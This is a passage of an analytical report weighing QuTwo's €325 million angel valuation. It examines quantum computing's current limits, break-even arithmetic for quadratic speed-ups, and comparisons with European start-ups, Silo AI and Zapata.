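| Quantinuum, February 2026 | 48 | Software corrects some errors, and researchers discard other runs |
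| Quantinuum, February 2026 | 94 | Researchers discard the run |
| IBM, July 2026 | 70 | Researchers discard the run |

Discarding runs wastes more computing time as calculations get longer. With 48 logical qubits, Dasu and colleagues kept about 62 per cent of runs after one round of correction. If every round kept the same share, fewer than 1 per cent of runs would remain after ten rounds.

A September benchmark gives a better overall comparison. *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers* (Proctor, Hart and colleagues, 2026) measured the largest standard circuit that each machine could run reliably, and how fast it ran. Several of the researchers work for Quantinuum, whose machine ran the largest circuit.

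| Machine | Largest circuit, in operations | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Google Willow | 216 | 20 million |
| IBM's ibm_boston | 204 | 310,000 |
| Quantinuum Helios | 1,504 | 303 |

Breaking a standard 2,048-bit encryption key would take about 250 million of these operations, and calculating the energy of a molecule important in nitrogen fixation would take about 340 million. Today's machines fall short by a factor of more than 100,000. At the past rate of improvement, machines without error correction would not close the gap until 2050 to 2070. When Proctor and colleagues added a simple error-correcting code to Helios, the largest circuit it could run shrank to 40 operations because the code used up so many qubits and steps.

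### Two claims of quantum advantage

In July, IBM (2026) and the University of Chicago announced that a quantum computer had done in 15 minutes a task that is impractical for classical computers. The task was to produce random strings of bits with the probabilities set by a particular quantum circuit. The accompanying paper, *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (2026), describes a way to certify the quality of such samples without simulating the hard circuit.

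Other researchers soon undermined the claim by calculating the exact probabilities of all the samples from IBM's 70-qubit circuit, which was easier to do because the qubits sat in a line. IBM's team then arranged 64 qubits in a ring. In November, *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments* (Qiu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) showed that eight Nvidia GPUs could match that experiment in 864 seconds, against 870 on the quantum computer. The GPUs' samples also had a higher certified fidelity, at least 0.908 compared with 0.349 for IBM's, where 1 is perfect.

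The weakness came from the error checks. IBM's team could add T gates only where they wouldn't disturb the checks, and 313 of the 314 ended up in the last 23 of the circuit's 73 layers, where they add little work for a classical computer. A different design might avoid this problem, so the result doesn't rule out a lasting advantage on similar hardware.

Quantinuum's September result is safer from this kind of reply because its advantage rests on a mathematical proof. *Unconditional and exponentially large violation of classicality* (Benedetti, Marin-Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which a referee secretly picks half of all strings of a certain length. The player receives one quantum state, a superposition of the chosen strings, and has to name a string from the other half.

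With two bits there are four strings: 00, 01, 10 and 11. Suppose the referee picks 00 and 01. A classical player can measure the state, see 00, and guess one of the other three strings. Two of those are right, so the chance of winning is 67 per cent, but it falls to almost exactly 50 per cent with 37 bits. A quantum player can turn the state into a superposition of the strings in the other half and, on a perfect machine, win every time. Swayne (2026) reports in *Game On* that Quantinuum's computer beat the classical limit with strings of up to 37 bits and up to 55 qubits.

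Winning this game has no obvious business use. The quantum player's advantage depends on receiving only one copy of the state. Benedetti and colleagues show that a classical player would usually win too if given enough copies, with the number needed roughly proportional to the length of the strings. A bank can read its payment records as often as it likes, so this limit never applies to it. The game is better understood as a test of whether a machine really uses quantum effects.

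### Roadmaps to 2029

- IBM plans to link several processors into a machine with at least 1,000 physical qubits by 2027. In 2029 it plans to deliver Starling, which IBM (2026) expects to be the first fault-tolerant quantum computer, meaning one that keeps errors under control throughout a long calculation. The target is about 200 logical qubits and 100 million operations, according to EconoTimes' *IBM Targets 2029 Starling System With About 200 Logical Qubits*.
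- Quantinuum also aims to achieve fault tolerance by 2029.
- Google's published roadmap has milestones rather than dates, and ends with a machine of about a million physical qubits.
- IQM will deliver LUMI-IQ, a quantum computer for CSC's new data centre in Kajaani, Finland, in stages from 2027 to 2029.

These are plans, and outside checks are still under way. In October, IBM entered the third stage of a programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, in which independent experts test whether a company can build a fault-tolerant machine (IBM, 2026).

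LUMI-IQ matters to QuTwo because it will be in Finland and Kuan Yen Tan co-founded its supplier, IQM. LUMI lists three stages: 150 physical qubits with early error correction in 2027, more reliable logical qubits in 2028, and IQM's more advanced Halocene H5 system in 2029. It doesn't give the number of logical qubits for any stage. At Quantinuum's ratio of 73 physical qubits per logical qubit, the first machine would have two logical qubits. That machine should be useful for learning and research, but not for planning Metsä's deliveries.

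Even Starling would have only about a seventh of the logical qubits that the encryption and molecule problems need. Sarlin wanted owners who could wait five to ten years, until 2031 to 2036. A much larger successor to Starling could arrive within that period, but not if the machines planned for 2029 are several years late.

### Why optimisation is a hard case

Grover's algorithm is the best-known quantum method for searching through possible plans. It starts with all *N* plans in superposition, each with an amplitude of 1/√N. In every round, it flips the sign of the amplitude of any plan that is good enough, then reflects all the amplitudes about their average. If only one plan is good enough, its amplitude grows by about 2/√N per round at first, so it approaches 1 after roughly √N rounds. A classical search that checks one plan at a time needs about *N* checks.

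This is a quadratic speed-up, so for a trillion plans the quantum computer needs about a million rounds. But each round takes much longer than a classical check, because the machine has to score the plans with slow, error-corrected operations.

Suppose a classical step takes 10 nanoseconds and a quantum step takes 1 millisecond. The two machines finish together when

N × 10 nanoseconds = √N × 1 millisecond

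This gives √N = 100,000, so both take 100 seconds. The quantum computer is faster only on problems that take longer than that. Classical searches are also easy to divide among many processors. With 10,000 processors, the classical search takes as long as the quantum one at √N = 1 billion. Both then take a million seconds, or about 11.6 days, which is too long for Metsä to wait for a plan for tomorrow's deliveries.

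A bigger speed-up changes the result completely. With a cubic speed-up the quantum computer needs the cube root of *N* steps, and with a quartic one the fourth root:

| Speed-up | Break-even against one processor | Against 10,000 processors |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 100 seconds | 11.6 days |
| Cubic | 0.3 seconds | 32 seconds |
| Quartic | 0.05 seconds | 1 second |

Babbush and colleagues (2021) made this argument in *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage*. They concluded that quadratic speed-ups would not give early fault-tolerant machines an advantage, even if error-corrected operations were ten times faster than they assumed, but that quartic speed-ups looked much more practical. Hoefler, Häner and Troyer (2023) compared a hypothetical quantum computer with 10,000 logical qubits to a single modern chip in *Disentangling Hype from Practicality*. They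 also found quadratic speed-ups insufficient without large improvements in hardware and software.

The millisecond figure favors quantum computing. Hoefler, Häner and Troyer assumed that one error-corrected operation takes 10 microseconds, so scoring the plans in a millisecond allows only 100 operations in a row. At Helios's benchmark speed, 100 operations would take a third of a second, and breaking even with just one classical processor would take about four months.

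Faster hardware would help, however, because the break-even time depends on the square of the quantum step time. If engineers made quantum steps 100 times faster, the break-even time would fall from 11.6 days to 100 seconds. But good classical solvers check far fewer than *N* plans, which makes them harder for a quantum computer to beat. Researchers have designed quantum versions of these solvers, but they also offer at most about a quadratic speed-up.

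### Could newer algorithms do better?

Decoded quantum interferometry (DQI), introduced in *Optimization by decoded quantum interferometry* (Jordan, Shutty and colleagues, 2025), is the most interesting attempt to get around this limit. Instead of searching through plans, DQI creates a superposition in which better answers have larger amplitudes. The computer first solves a decoding problem, much like the one a phone solves when it repairs a garbled message, and a better decoder leads to better answers. It then applies a quantum version of the Fourier transform to produce the superposition.

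On one artificial problem, fitting a polynomial through as many allowed points as possible, DQI finds better answers than any efficient classical method known when the paper appeared. The apparent speed-up is far greater than quadratic. But that problem has an algebraic structure that lets fast decoders work, and nobody has shown that planning delivery routes or buying wood has a similar structure. On a less structured problem, DQI beat simulated annealing, but a classical method designed for that problem did better than DQI.

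Another group of algorithms, including the hybrid loop in which a classical computer repeatedly adjusts a short quantum program, has no proven general speed-up for optimisation. They might still work well in practice, as many classical methods do, but researchers need larger machines to find out. DQI is a good reason not to rule out quantum optimisation, but it doesn't yet show that Metsä should expect a benefit.

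### Finance

Amplitude estimation, the quantum method for risk calculations, also offers a quadratic speed-up. Banks can split these calculations among as many processors as they like, because each simulated future is independent of the others. The comparison with 10,000 processors is therefore realistic for OP Pohjola.

Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a group of shares. Stamatopoulos and Zeng (2024) estimated in *Derivative Pricing using Quantum Signal Processing* that a quantum advantage in pricing certain complex derivatives would take 4,700 logical qubits and a billion T gates, performed at 45 million per second. Starling's targets are about 4 per cent as many logical qubits and a tenth as many operations. With magic states as good as Google's, a billion T gates would produce about 100,000 errors.

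The estimate may fall, since this method already cut the T gates about sixteenfold. The estimate also covers only one kind of calculation, and OP Pohjola's risk models could be easier or harder. It would be useful for the joint research unit to make a similar estimate for those models.

In September 2025, HSBC and IBM reported a more immediate success in using records of bond trades to predict whether a customer would accept the bank's quoted price. A quantum computer transformed the data, and ordinary machine-learning models then made the predictions. These were up to 34 per cent better than those made from the original data.

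The gain disappeared when the researchers replaced the quantum computer with a perfect simulation, and they suggested that hardware noise had helped. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, a frequent critic of exaggerated quantum claims, dismissed the idea that this was a quantum advantage. His objection is convincing because a bank can add noise to its data with an ordinary computer. A fair test would compare the quantum version with many classical transformations, including random ones, on trades from a later period. Without such a test, the experiment is weak evidence that OP Pohjola could make money from today's quantum hardware.

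### Logistics

Route planning needs many qubits even for short routes. In a simple QUBO for one truck, each variable records whether a particular stop comes at a particular place in the route, so 14 stops need 14 × 14 = 196 variables. That would leave only four of Starling's 200 logical qubits for the calculation itself. A laptop can find the optimal 14-stop route in about three million simple steps, which takes well under a second.

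Other ways of writing the problem use fewer qubits but usually need more operations. A hybrid system could also give the quantum computer only the hardest part of a large plan. The quantum computer would still have to solve that part better than Gurobi or a specialised routing program, and improve the whole plan enough to justify the extra effort.

Chemistry is a better prospect, because molecules are quantum systems and quantum computers may give some chemical calculations much more than a quadratic speed-up. A forest company could one day use such calculations to study wood fibres or new materials, but Metsä's project with QuTwo covers wood purchasing and tissue production.

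### Does AI face an efficiency wall?

QuTwo argues, in part, that AI faces an efficiency wall that quantum computing may help it get past. If there is such a wall, it concerns cost and energy, since AI's abilities were still rising fast through 2026.

It is hard to find work inside a large AI model that a quantum computer could do more cheaply, because such models handle huge amounts of data and loading data is one of the weakest points of quantum computing. Hoefler, Häner and Troyer calculated that even their hypothetical machine with 10,000 logical qubits could take in only about 1 gigabit per second. A language model with 70 billion weights, stored at 8 bits each, contains 560 gigabits, so reading it once at that speed would take more than nine minutes. A current Nvidia H200 GPU can read the same amount from its memory in about 15 milliseconds. When a standard model serves one user, all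 its weights must be read for every token it writes.

A quantum memory could in theory let a quantum computer access many pieces of data in superposition. Nobody has built one at anything near the scale needed. It would also need hardware for every piece of stored data, and a classical computer with as much hardware could do a lot of the work in parallel.

The HHL algorithm has raised hopes for machine learning because it can solve some very large systems of equations exponentially faster than known classical methods. However, it needs the data in quantum form and produces a quantum state rather than a list of numbers. If a customer needs all the numbers, reading them out can cancel the gain. Tang's work on recommendation software is another reason for caution, because an ordinary computer with similar access to the data turned out to be nearly as fast. *Fault-tolerant execution of error-corrected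 quantum algorithms* (2026) reports an HHL experiment on Helios in which results indicated errors more than 30 per cent of the time.

*Towards provably efficient quantum algorithms for large-scale machine-learning models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a theoretical training algorithm whose running time grows very slowly with the size of the model. But the running time also grows with the square of the number of training steps, and the method works only for models whose weights are mostly zero and whose training is stable in a particular way. For 100,000 training steps, the square is 10 billion, and that many operations at a millisecond each would alone take almost four months. No known quantum algorithm offers a practical speed-up for training or running today's large models from start to finish.

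Quantum computers could save energy more easily than time. If 10,000 GPUs drew 7 megawatts and a quantum computer with its cooling drew 100 kilowatts, the quantum computer could take 70 times as long and still use no more energy. But customers can't get that saving until there is a quantum algorithm for the job. Until then, QuTwo's conventional work on making models smaller addresses high AI costs much more directly than its quantum plans do.

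### Which preparation would still be useful if the hardware were late?

QuTwo argues that companies can't wait for finished machines. When QuTwo launched, The Quantum Insider described the fear that useful quantum computers might arrive suddenly and leave unprepared companies behind, when most don't yet know which of their calculations could benefit. Finding out can take a large company years, and few people understand both quantum algorithms and an industry such as papermaking.

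But Sarlin expects a gradual change, which makes preparing early less urgent. Customers should also get some warning, because a bank that needs 4,700 logical qubits will probably see machines with 200 first, and can watch estimates for its own problem fall in the meantime. The case for starting now depends on how much of the work would be useful without a quantum computer.

| Preparation | Useful without quantum hardware? |
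|---|---|
| Clean data and connections to company systems | Yes, for any planning software |
| A mathematical model of costs and rules | Yes, with an ordinary solver |
| Records of the best classical results | Yes, and essential for judging later quantum claims |
| Staff training in quantum algorithms | Partly |
| Programs tuned to today's quantum chips | Hardly at all |

Programs written for today's chips may not suit future quantum computers. Proctor and colleagues point out that rotating a qubit by an arbitrary angle, a common operation, is easy on current machines but will probably be among the most demanding on error-corrected ones, which have to build each rotation from dozens of other gates. A program that uses many rotations would need a new design.

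Criminals can copy encrypted data now and read it later if a quantum computer breaks the encryption. OP Pohjola therefore has to replace vulnerable encryption now, whether or not quantum computers ever improve its investments. This work is separate from optimisation, and QuTwo doesn't seem to offer it.

Companies that want practice with real hardware will also have a cheaper option than a large partnership. LUMI plans to open LUMI-IQ to industrial research projects, with training, expert support and a library of worked examples. Deployment is due in autumn 2027, a few months before Zalando's current contract with QuTwo ends.

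## Is €325 million a high price?

€325 million is a high price by most measures. It is nearly seven times the median valuation of European companies raising Series A or B rounds, which normally follow a start-up's first "seed" funding. It is also roughly 30 to 50 times a year's contracted revenue. The price looks modest only compared with the valuations of a few AI laboratories that have each raised more than a billion dollars. QuTwo could still be a good investment, but it would probably have to be worth more than €5 billion to return ten times the angels' money.

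### Price and revenue

The €325 million valuation is about 16 times the €20 million of contracts that QuTwo reported in May. That ratio flatters the company, because investors normally compare a price with one year's revenue and at least some of these contracts run for longer. QuTwo hasn't disclosed how long they last on average, so the yearly ratio depends on an assumption:

| If the €20m is spread over | Revenue per year | Valuation divided by yearly revenue |
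|---|---|---|
| One year | €20m | 16 |
| Two years | €10m | 33 |
| Three years | €6.7m | 49 |

Zalando's contract covers two years, so the middle row is a reasonable guess. If only €14.5 million of the total were firm, the ratio in that row would rise to 45.

Whether 33 times revenue is too much depends on what kind of company QuTwo becomes. A software company can add customers without adding nearly as many staff, so buyers pay much more for its revenue than for a consultancy's. Suppose they pay 10 times yearly revenue for a fast-growing software company and twice yearly revenue for a consultancy. These are rough assumptions, but they show how much of the price depends on the future:

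| Part of the €325m | QuTwo as a software company | QuTwo as a consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Cash from the round | €25m | €25m |
| Existing business, at €10m a year | €100m | €20m |
| Everything else | €200m | €280m |

Growth that hasn't happened yet, the founders' reputation and the chance that quantum computing pays off make up between 62 and 86 per cent of the valuation.

QuTwo could grow enough to justify the price. At a valuation of 10 times revenue, it would need sales of €32.5 million a year. A company that started at €10 million and doubled its sales every year would reach that in under two years. At twice revenue, QuTwo would need €162.5 million, which is about what 800 employees would bring in at €200,000 each.

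### What would the angels need QuTwo to become?

People who invest in start-ups expect to lose money on many of them, so they look for companies that could return ten times the investment or more. The angels' stake will also shrink as QuTwo sells more shares. Three later rounds that each sold about 16 per cent of the company would leave them with 60 per cent of their original percentage. To make ten times their money, they would then need a company worth

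€325 million × 10 ÷ 0.6 = €5.4 billion

Less ambitious goals also require a much larger company than today's. The last column assumes the angels wait eight years, within Sarlin's horizon of five to ten.

| Angels' goal | Value QuTwo has to reach | Return per year over eight years |
|---|---|---|
| Get their money back | €542m | 0% |
| Three times their money | €1.6bn | 15% |
| Ten times their money | €5.4bn | 33% |

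Very few European start-ups reach €5.4 billion. The *Q1 2026 European Venture Report* from the data company PitchBook (Rajan and Allaway, 2026) puts the German robot maker NEURA Robotics at €5 billion after it raised €1.5 billion in March. The biggest European stock market listing it reports for that quarter, by General Oceans, was worth €3.5 billion.

The angels' €325 million valuation of QuTwo is far higher than the median European exit, meaning a sale or listing that lets investors cash out. That median reached a record €59.2 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Crowdfund Insider's *European VC Valuations Surge in Early 2026, Driven by Later-Stage Deals* (2026). The median listing was larger, at €253.8 million, but still below QuTwo's valuation.

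A fairly small chance of a very large success can still justify the price. An investor who wants 10 per cent a year needs to expect 2.1 times the money back after eight years. If QuTwo either reached €5.4 billion or became worthless, the chance of success would need to be about 21 per cent. If failure still returned half the money, because QuTwo's AI business kept some value, a 17 per cent chance would be enough.

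Rajan and Allaway count around 11,000 venture-backed AI companies in Europe, and PitchBook's forecasting model rates only 72 of them as likely to go public. QuTwo has far better prospects than the average company in that group, but a one-in-five or one-in-six chance of reaching €5.4 billion is still a high estimate for a company that launched in February.

### European start-ups at a similar stage

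QuTwo looks very expensive for a first outside round compared with PitchBook's figures for early 2026, as reported by Crowdfund Insider. The fairest comparison uses QuTwo's pre-money valuation of €300 million, since PitchBook's medians are also pre-money.

| Stage, first quarter of 2026 | Median round | Median pre-money valuation | QuTwo's €300m as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed and seed | €2.0m | €6.0m | 50 |
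| Series A and B | €17.0m | €44.2m | 6.8 |
| Series C and D | €83.6m | €940.6m | 0.3 |

The gap was wider in 2025. DevelopmentCorporate, a business blog that uses PitchBook's data, gives full-year median valuations of €5 million for pre-seed and seed rounds and €34.9 million for Series A and B. QuTwo's value was 60 times the pre-seed and seed median and almost nine times the Series A and B median.

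Series A and B rounds are a better comparison than seed rounds, because most companies raising seed money don't have 50 scientists and a contract with Zalando. In the United States, AI companies are worth roughly twice as much as other companies at Series A, according to The Next Web's *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars* (2026). Doubling the European median for Series A and B to account for this gives €88 million, still less than a third of QuTwo's valuation. Being based in the United States wouldn't explain the difference either, since PitchBook (2026) reports a median of $18.4 million for American seed rounds, about a nineteenth of QuTwo's valuation in dollars.

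The amount QuTwo raised was much less unusual. Tech.eu's *More capital, fewer deals* (2026) reports that European technology companies raised €44.1 billion in just over 1,740 deals in the first half of 2026, an average of about €25 million per deal. The Finnish average was almost the same, with €1.3 billion raised across 53 deals, according to Tech.eu's *Finland's top-funded tech companies in H1 2026* (2026). A few giant rounds pull both averages up, but €25 million was clearly not an extraordinary sum for the year.

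The angels' €25 million bought only 7.7 per cent of QuTwo. In a typical seed round, investors put €2 million into a company valued at €6 million before the round and get a quarter of it. If QuTwo had sold a quarter for €25 million, it would have been worth €100 million after the round.

### AI laboratories and NestAI

TechCrunch's *Peter Sarlin’s QuTwo reaches $380M valuation in angel round* calls the round "somewhat modest" compared with those of other new European AI companies. A week earlier, Ineffable Intelligence, founded by the former DeepMind researcher David Silver, had raised $1.1 billion. AMI Labs, founded by the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, had raised $1.03 billion. If investors had bought a quarter of each company, both would be worth more than $4 billion.

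Those companies aren't very comparable to QuTwo. They are trying to invent new kinds of AI, which takes enormous computing budgets, and their investors are paying for the small chance of a breakthrough that changes the industry. QuTwo adapts existing methods to particular customers' problems. That is less risky, but a $100 billion outcome is much harder to imagine. PitchBook files the AMI Labs deal under "seed", although it was more than 400 times the size of the median seed round, so the label is little help in judging what a first round should cost.

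NestAI is a closer match in that it shares QuTwo's executive chairman, family office and home country. TechCrunch reports that it raised about $115 million in a round led by Finland's sovereign fund and Nokia. Those investors backed Sarlin with four times as much money as QuTwo's angels did. If they bought 30 per cent of NestAI, it was worth about the same as QuTwo. If they bought 20 per cent, it was worth $575 million. But NestAI develops unmanned vehicles and has defence customers, at a time when European governments are spending heavily on defence.

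### Quantum companies

Multiverse Computing and Classiq are closer to QuTwo's business. Classiq raised $110 million in May 2025, and Multiverse raised about €189 million in June. If new investors bought a fifth of each company, Multiverse was worth about €945 million and Classiq $550 million. QuTwo looks cheaper than either on that assumption, but both had spent years developing products, while QuTwo was still looking for the first paying customer for its platform.

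Quanscient, a smaller Finnish firm, is a good comparison because, like QuTwo, it earns money on ordinary computers while it prepares for quantum ones. It sells engineering simulations in the cloud and develops quantum algorithms, and it raised €10 million in a Series A round in May 2026 (Quanscient, 2026). If its investors bought a fifth of the company, it was worth €50 million, less than a sixth of QuTwo's valuation. QuantrolOx, an Anglo-Finnish company whose software keeps quantum computers working efficiently, raised €12 million in October, according to Tech.eu's *Anglo-Finnish Oxford University quantum spinout QuantrolOx raises €12M* (2026). Neither firm has a founder who has sold a company for $665 million, which probably explains much of the gap.

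Although Kuan Yen Tan co-founded IQM, it is the weakest comparison in this group because it makes quantum computers and needs factories. *The Deep Brief with Jan Goetz*, an interview with IQM's chief executive on the website of the venture firm Vsquared, covers the company's $320 million Series B round and a small quantum computer that costs universities about €1 million. IQM's shares had begun trading by September 2026, so unlike QuTwo it has a daily market price, but that price mainly reflects investors' appetite for quantum hardware. IQM could lose customers to IBM or increase its sales without QuTwo's business moving in the same direction.

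### Silo AI's sale price

AMD paid a little over €600 million for Silo AI, or roughly €2 million for each of its 300 or so employees. The angels valued QuTwo at up to €6.5 million for each of its 50 or so scientists and engineers. If Silo AI's yearly revenue was between €100,000 and €200,000 per employee, a plausible range for a specialist consultancy, AMD paid 10 to 20 times revenue. QuTwo's ratio of valuation to revenue is probably two or three times as high.

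AMD also had reasons to pay more than the angels. It bought the whole company, so it could direct the staff to work on software for its own chips. The angels bought a small stake that gave them little control, and buyers usually pay less per share for such stakes.

At a €325 million valuation, the angels would gain little from a repeat of the Silo AI sale. If QuTwo also sold for about €609 million, and their percentage stake had shrunk to 60 per cent of its original size, they would make about 12 per cent in total. That would be a disappointing result for them, however good it was for the founders.

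### Do the founders, contracts or scarcity explain the price?

The Next Web argues that investors priced QuTwo as "a founder-led second act" rather than as a normal young company. That is the best single explanation, because Sarlin got Silo AI past several points where a new company can fail.

But the whole price is hard to justify by the founders' record alone. If investors doubled the €44.2 million median because QuTwo is an AI company, then doubled it again because the founders' record made it twice as likely to succeed as a typical AI company at Series A, the valuation would be €177 million. To justify €325 million, they would have to believe that the founders' record would also make QuTwo much bigger if it succeeded, or that its contracts set it apart from other companies at that stage.

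QuTwo's €20 million in signed contracts helps justify the price. Few companies have that much business three months after a public launch, and the money lowers the risk that QuTwo runs out of cash. But the contracts are worth a lot more to an investor if they lead to software QuTwo can sell repeatedly, and the Zalando work, nearly half of the total, is mainly AI development for one retailer.

Companies like QuTwo aren't especially scarce. Multiverse, Quanscient and Strangeworks all offer investors some mixture of current software and hopes for quantum computing, and customers in Finland can also get hybrid computing and expert help from LUMI AI Factory, a public programme. But QuTwo's shares were scarce. TechCrunch reports that the company had relied on PostScriptum's money and wasn't looking for outside investors until its launch attracted interest. Sarlin then turned away venture funds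 and companies, and sold only one-thirteenth of the company to the investors he preferred. Because QuTwo didn't need the money, he could refuse low offers.

That makes the price a weaker guide to the company's value. If 40 wealthy people each want to put €625,000 into Sarlin's next company, the round sells out at a €325 million valuation, but it could also sell out at €200 million.

### Are European customers really buying European?

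Another explanation is that European companies and governments want to depend less on American technology, which should help a supplier in Helsinki. TechCrunch mentions this demand as a reason for investors' interest. There is good evidence of public purchasing and investment, but it mostly concerns other kinds of company:

- LUMI AI Factory chose IQM to supply its quantum computer, as IQM's customer announcement *LUMI AI Factory Selects IQM's Staged Path* (2026) describes. This is a real order for a European product.
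- The French state bank Bpifrance helped lead a €115 million round for the quantum hardware company Quobly (2026), and the European Innovation Council's fund also took part.
- Finland's sovereign fund invested in NestAI.

All this money went into hardware or defence. A city or ministry buying a European quantum computer may have only a few suppliers, while a forest company looking to improve its delivery plans can choose from dozens of optimisation programs, some of them European.

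The EU's wider policy also supports QuTwo only indirectly. AI World links the company to the European Commission's AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025, which put computing infrastructure first and has since moved on to persuading companies to use AI. AI World cites a Commission figure that only 13.5 per cent of EU companies do so, but that was in 2024, and the EU's statistics office counted 20 per cent in 2025. More companies using AI means more potential customers for QuTwo, but they are just as free to buy from Microsoft, because the plan doesn't oblige private companies to choose a European supplier.

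Private buying is mixed. Zalando, for example, hired QuTwo but built its shopping assistant on an OpenAI model. Goetz says in the Vsquared interview that companies' business units now ask how to fit quantum computing into their daily work, which is the demand QuTwo hopes to serve. But he sells quantum computers and gives no figures for this demand.

Silo AI's history also weakens this argument. A customer who chose Silo AI in 2023 because it was European had an American supplier a year later. QuTwo's angels may one day want the same kind of sale, and American technology companies would be among the most likely buyers at €5.4 billion. Customers who care a lot about European ownership could ask for a contract that lets them leave if it changes. None of QuTwo's three known customers has disclosed such a clause.

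European demand is therefore a reason to expect some extra sales, especially to banks and public bodies. But it isn't enough to explain a price several times the European norm, because other European start-ups benefit from the same demand and the medians already include them.

### Zapata's failure

The Boston company Zapata, founded in 2017, had much the same idea as QuTwo. Its Orquestra platform split problems between quantum and ordinary computers and let customers change hardware without starting again. Fortune reported in 2020 that Orquestra worked with computers from IBM, Google, Honeywell, IonQ and Rigetti, and that Zapata had raised $31 million, partly from the venture arms of Honeywell, Comcast, Bosch and BASF.

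Its early successes were less solid than they seemed. The Spanish bank BBVA had tested Orquestra on pricing derivatives and told Fortune of a "quadratic speedup", giving the example of a calculation that fell from over an hour to eight minutes. This was probably an illustration and not a measurement, because someone seems to have taken the square root of 64 minutes. A quadratic speedup takes the square root of the number of steps, and doing the same to a time gives a different answer in each unit. The same 64 minutes is 3,840 seconds, which would fall to about 62 seconds.

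Zapata never turned this interest into enough revenue. Its 2023 revenue was about $5.7 million, and it lost about $30 million that year. By then it had renamed itself Zapata AI and was selling generative AI to industry. In spring 2024 it listed on Nasdaq by merging with a shell company, in a deal that valued it at $200 million, 35 times its 2023 revenue. Most of the shell's shareholders took their cash back, so the listing raised little money. Zapata stopped operating that October. A much smaller company, Zapata Quantum, restarted the business in 2025 after settling many of the old debts.

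QuTwo differs from Zapata in important ways. Zalando's contract alone commits about as much money per year as Zapata earned from all its customers in 2023. QuTwo has no known need to list its shares quickly, and a wealthy founder backs it. Its customers are also buying AI they can use now.

That last difference is only partly reassuring, because Zapata also moved into AI and still failed. It had to compete with AI companies that had no quantum research to pay for. QuTwo has a much stronger background in AI, but it faces the same cost problem if its quantum staff don't help it win or complete ordinary work. The main lesson from Zapata is that pilot projects don't necessarily lead to repeat sales. A famous bank can test quantum software for years, speak well of it in interviews and never become a large customer.

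### What has happened to prices since May?

QuTwo sold its shares in a very good market for AI companies. AI made up 61.3 per cent of European venture investment by value in the first quarter of 2026, up from 37.7 per cent at the end of 2025, according to Rajan and Allaway. Crowdfund Insider reports that 10.1 per cent of AI companies that raised money did so at a lower valuation than before, compared with 16.7 per cent of companies selling software by subscription. Rajan and Allaway warned that a change in sentiment about AI valuations could spread to the whole start-up market.

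Private investment stayed strong into the autumn. In October, Dina (2026) reported in *AI startups drive Europe's best funding quarter in four years* that European start-ups had just had their strongest quarter for funding since 2022. AI start-ups had also bought 195 other start-ups by then, which gives QuTwo's investors more possible buyers, though few start-ups could pay billions. In November, Tech.eu's *Investment in European startups surges to $81BN, but Europe faces challenges* (2026) reported that the venture firm Atomico estimated total investment in European start-ups at $81 billion but found that much of the money was going to a few companies. The recovery in valuations was also uneven. Didymus (2026), in *European VC valuations double for PE-backed deals*, reports that median valuations more than doubled in deals involving private equity firms, while the wider market recovered much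 less. QuTwo has no known private equity investor.

Public markets fell in the meantime. The Nasdaq Composite, an American share index with many technology companies, fell 5.5 per cent on 5 November, to about 12 per cent below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). An index of chip makers fell by a quarter over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026).

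If QuTwo's valuation fell by the same percentages, it would be €286 million or €244 million. Either fall would matter much less than the doubts about what kind of business QuTwo is. The comparison is also rough, because those falls start from the autumn's high prices rather than May's level, and QuTwo doesn't make chips or build data centres. The more serious danger is that a long slump makes investors cautious when QuTwo needs its next round.

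Old prices can become badly out of date. The Next Web's article on megadeals reports that American start-ups that last raised money in the 2021 boom now trade at a 59.1 per cent discount. The same discount would put QuTwo at €133 million. The article also reports that the median American AI company's valuation rose 2.2-fold between rounds in 2026. The same increase would put QuTwo at €715 million.

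QuTwo doesn't seem to have raised more money or received a new valuation since May. Its customer announcements in June and July didn't include a new share price. The €325 million valuation was therefore set before the autumn fall and before Zalando reported how little of its contract QuTwo had delivered.
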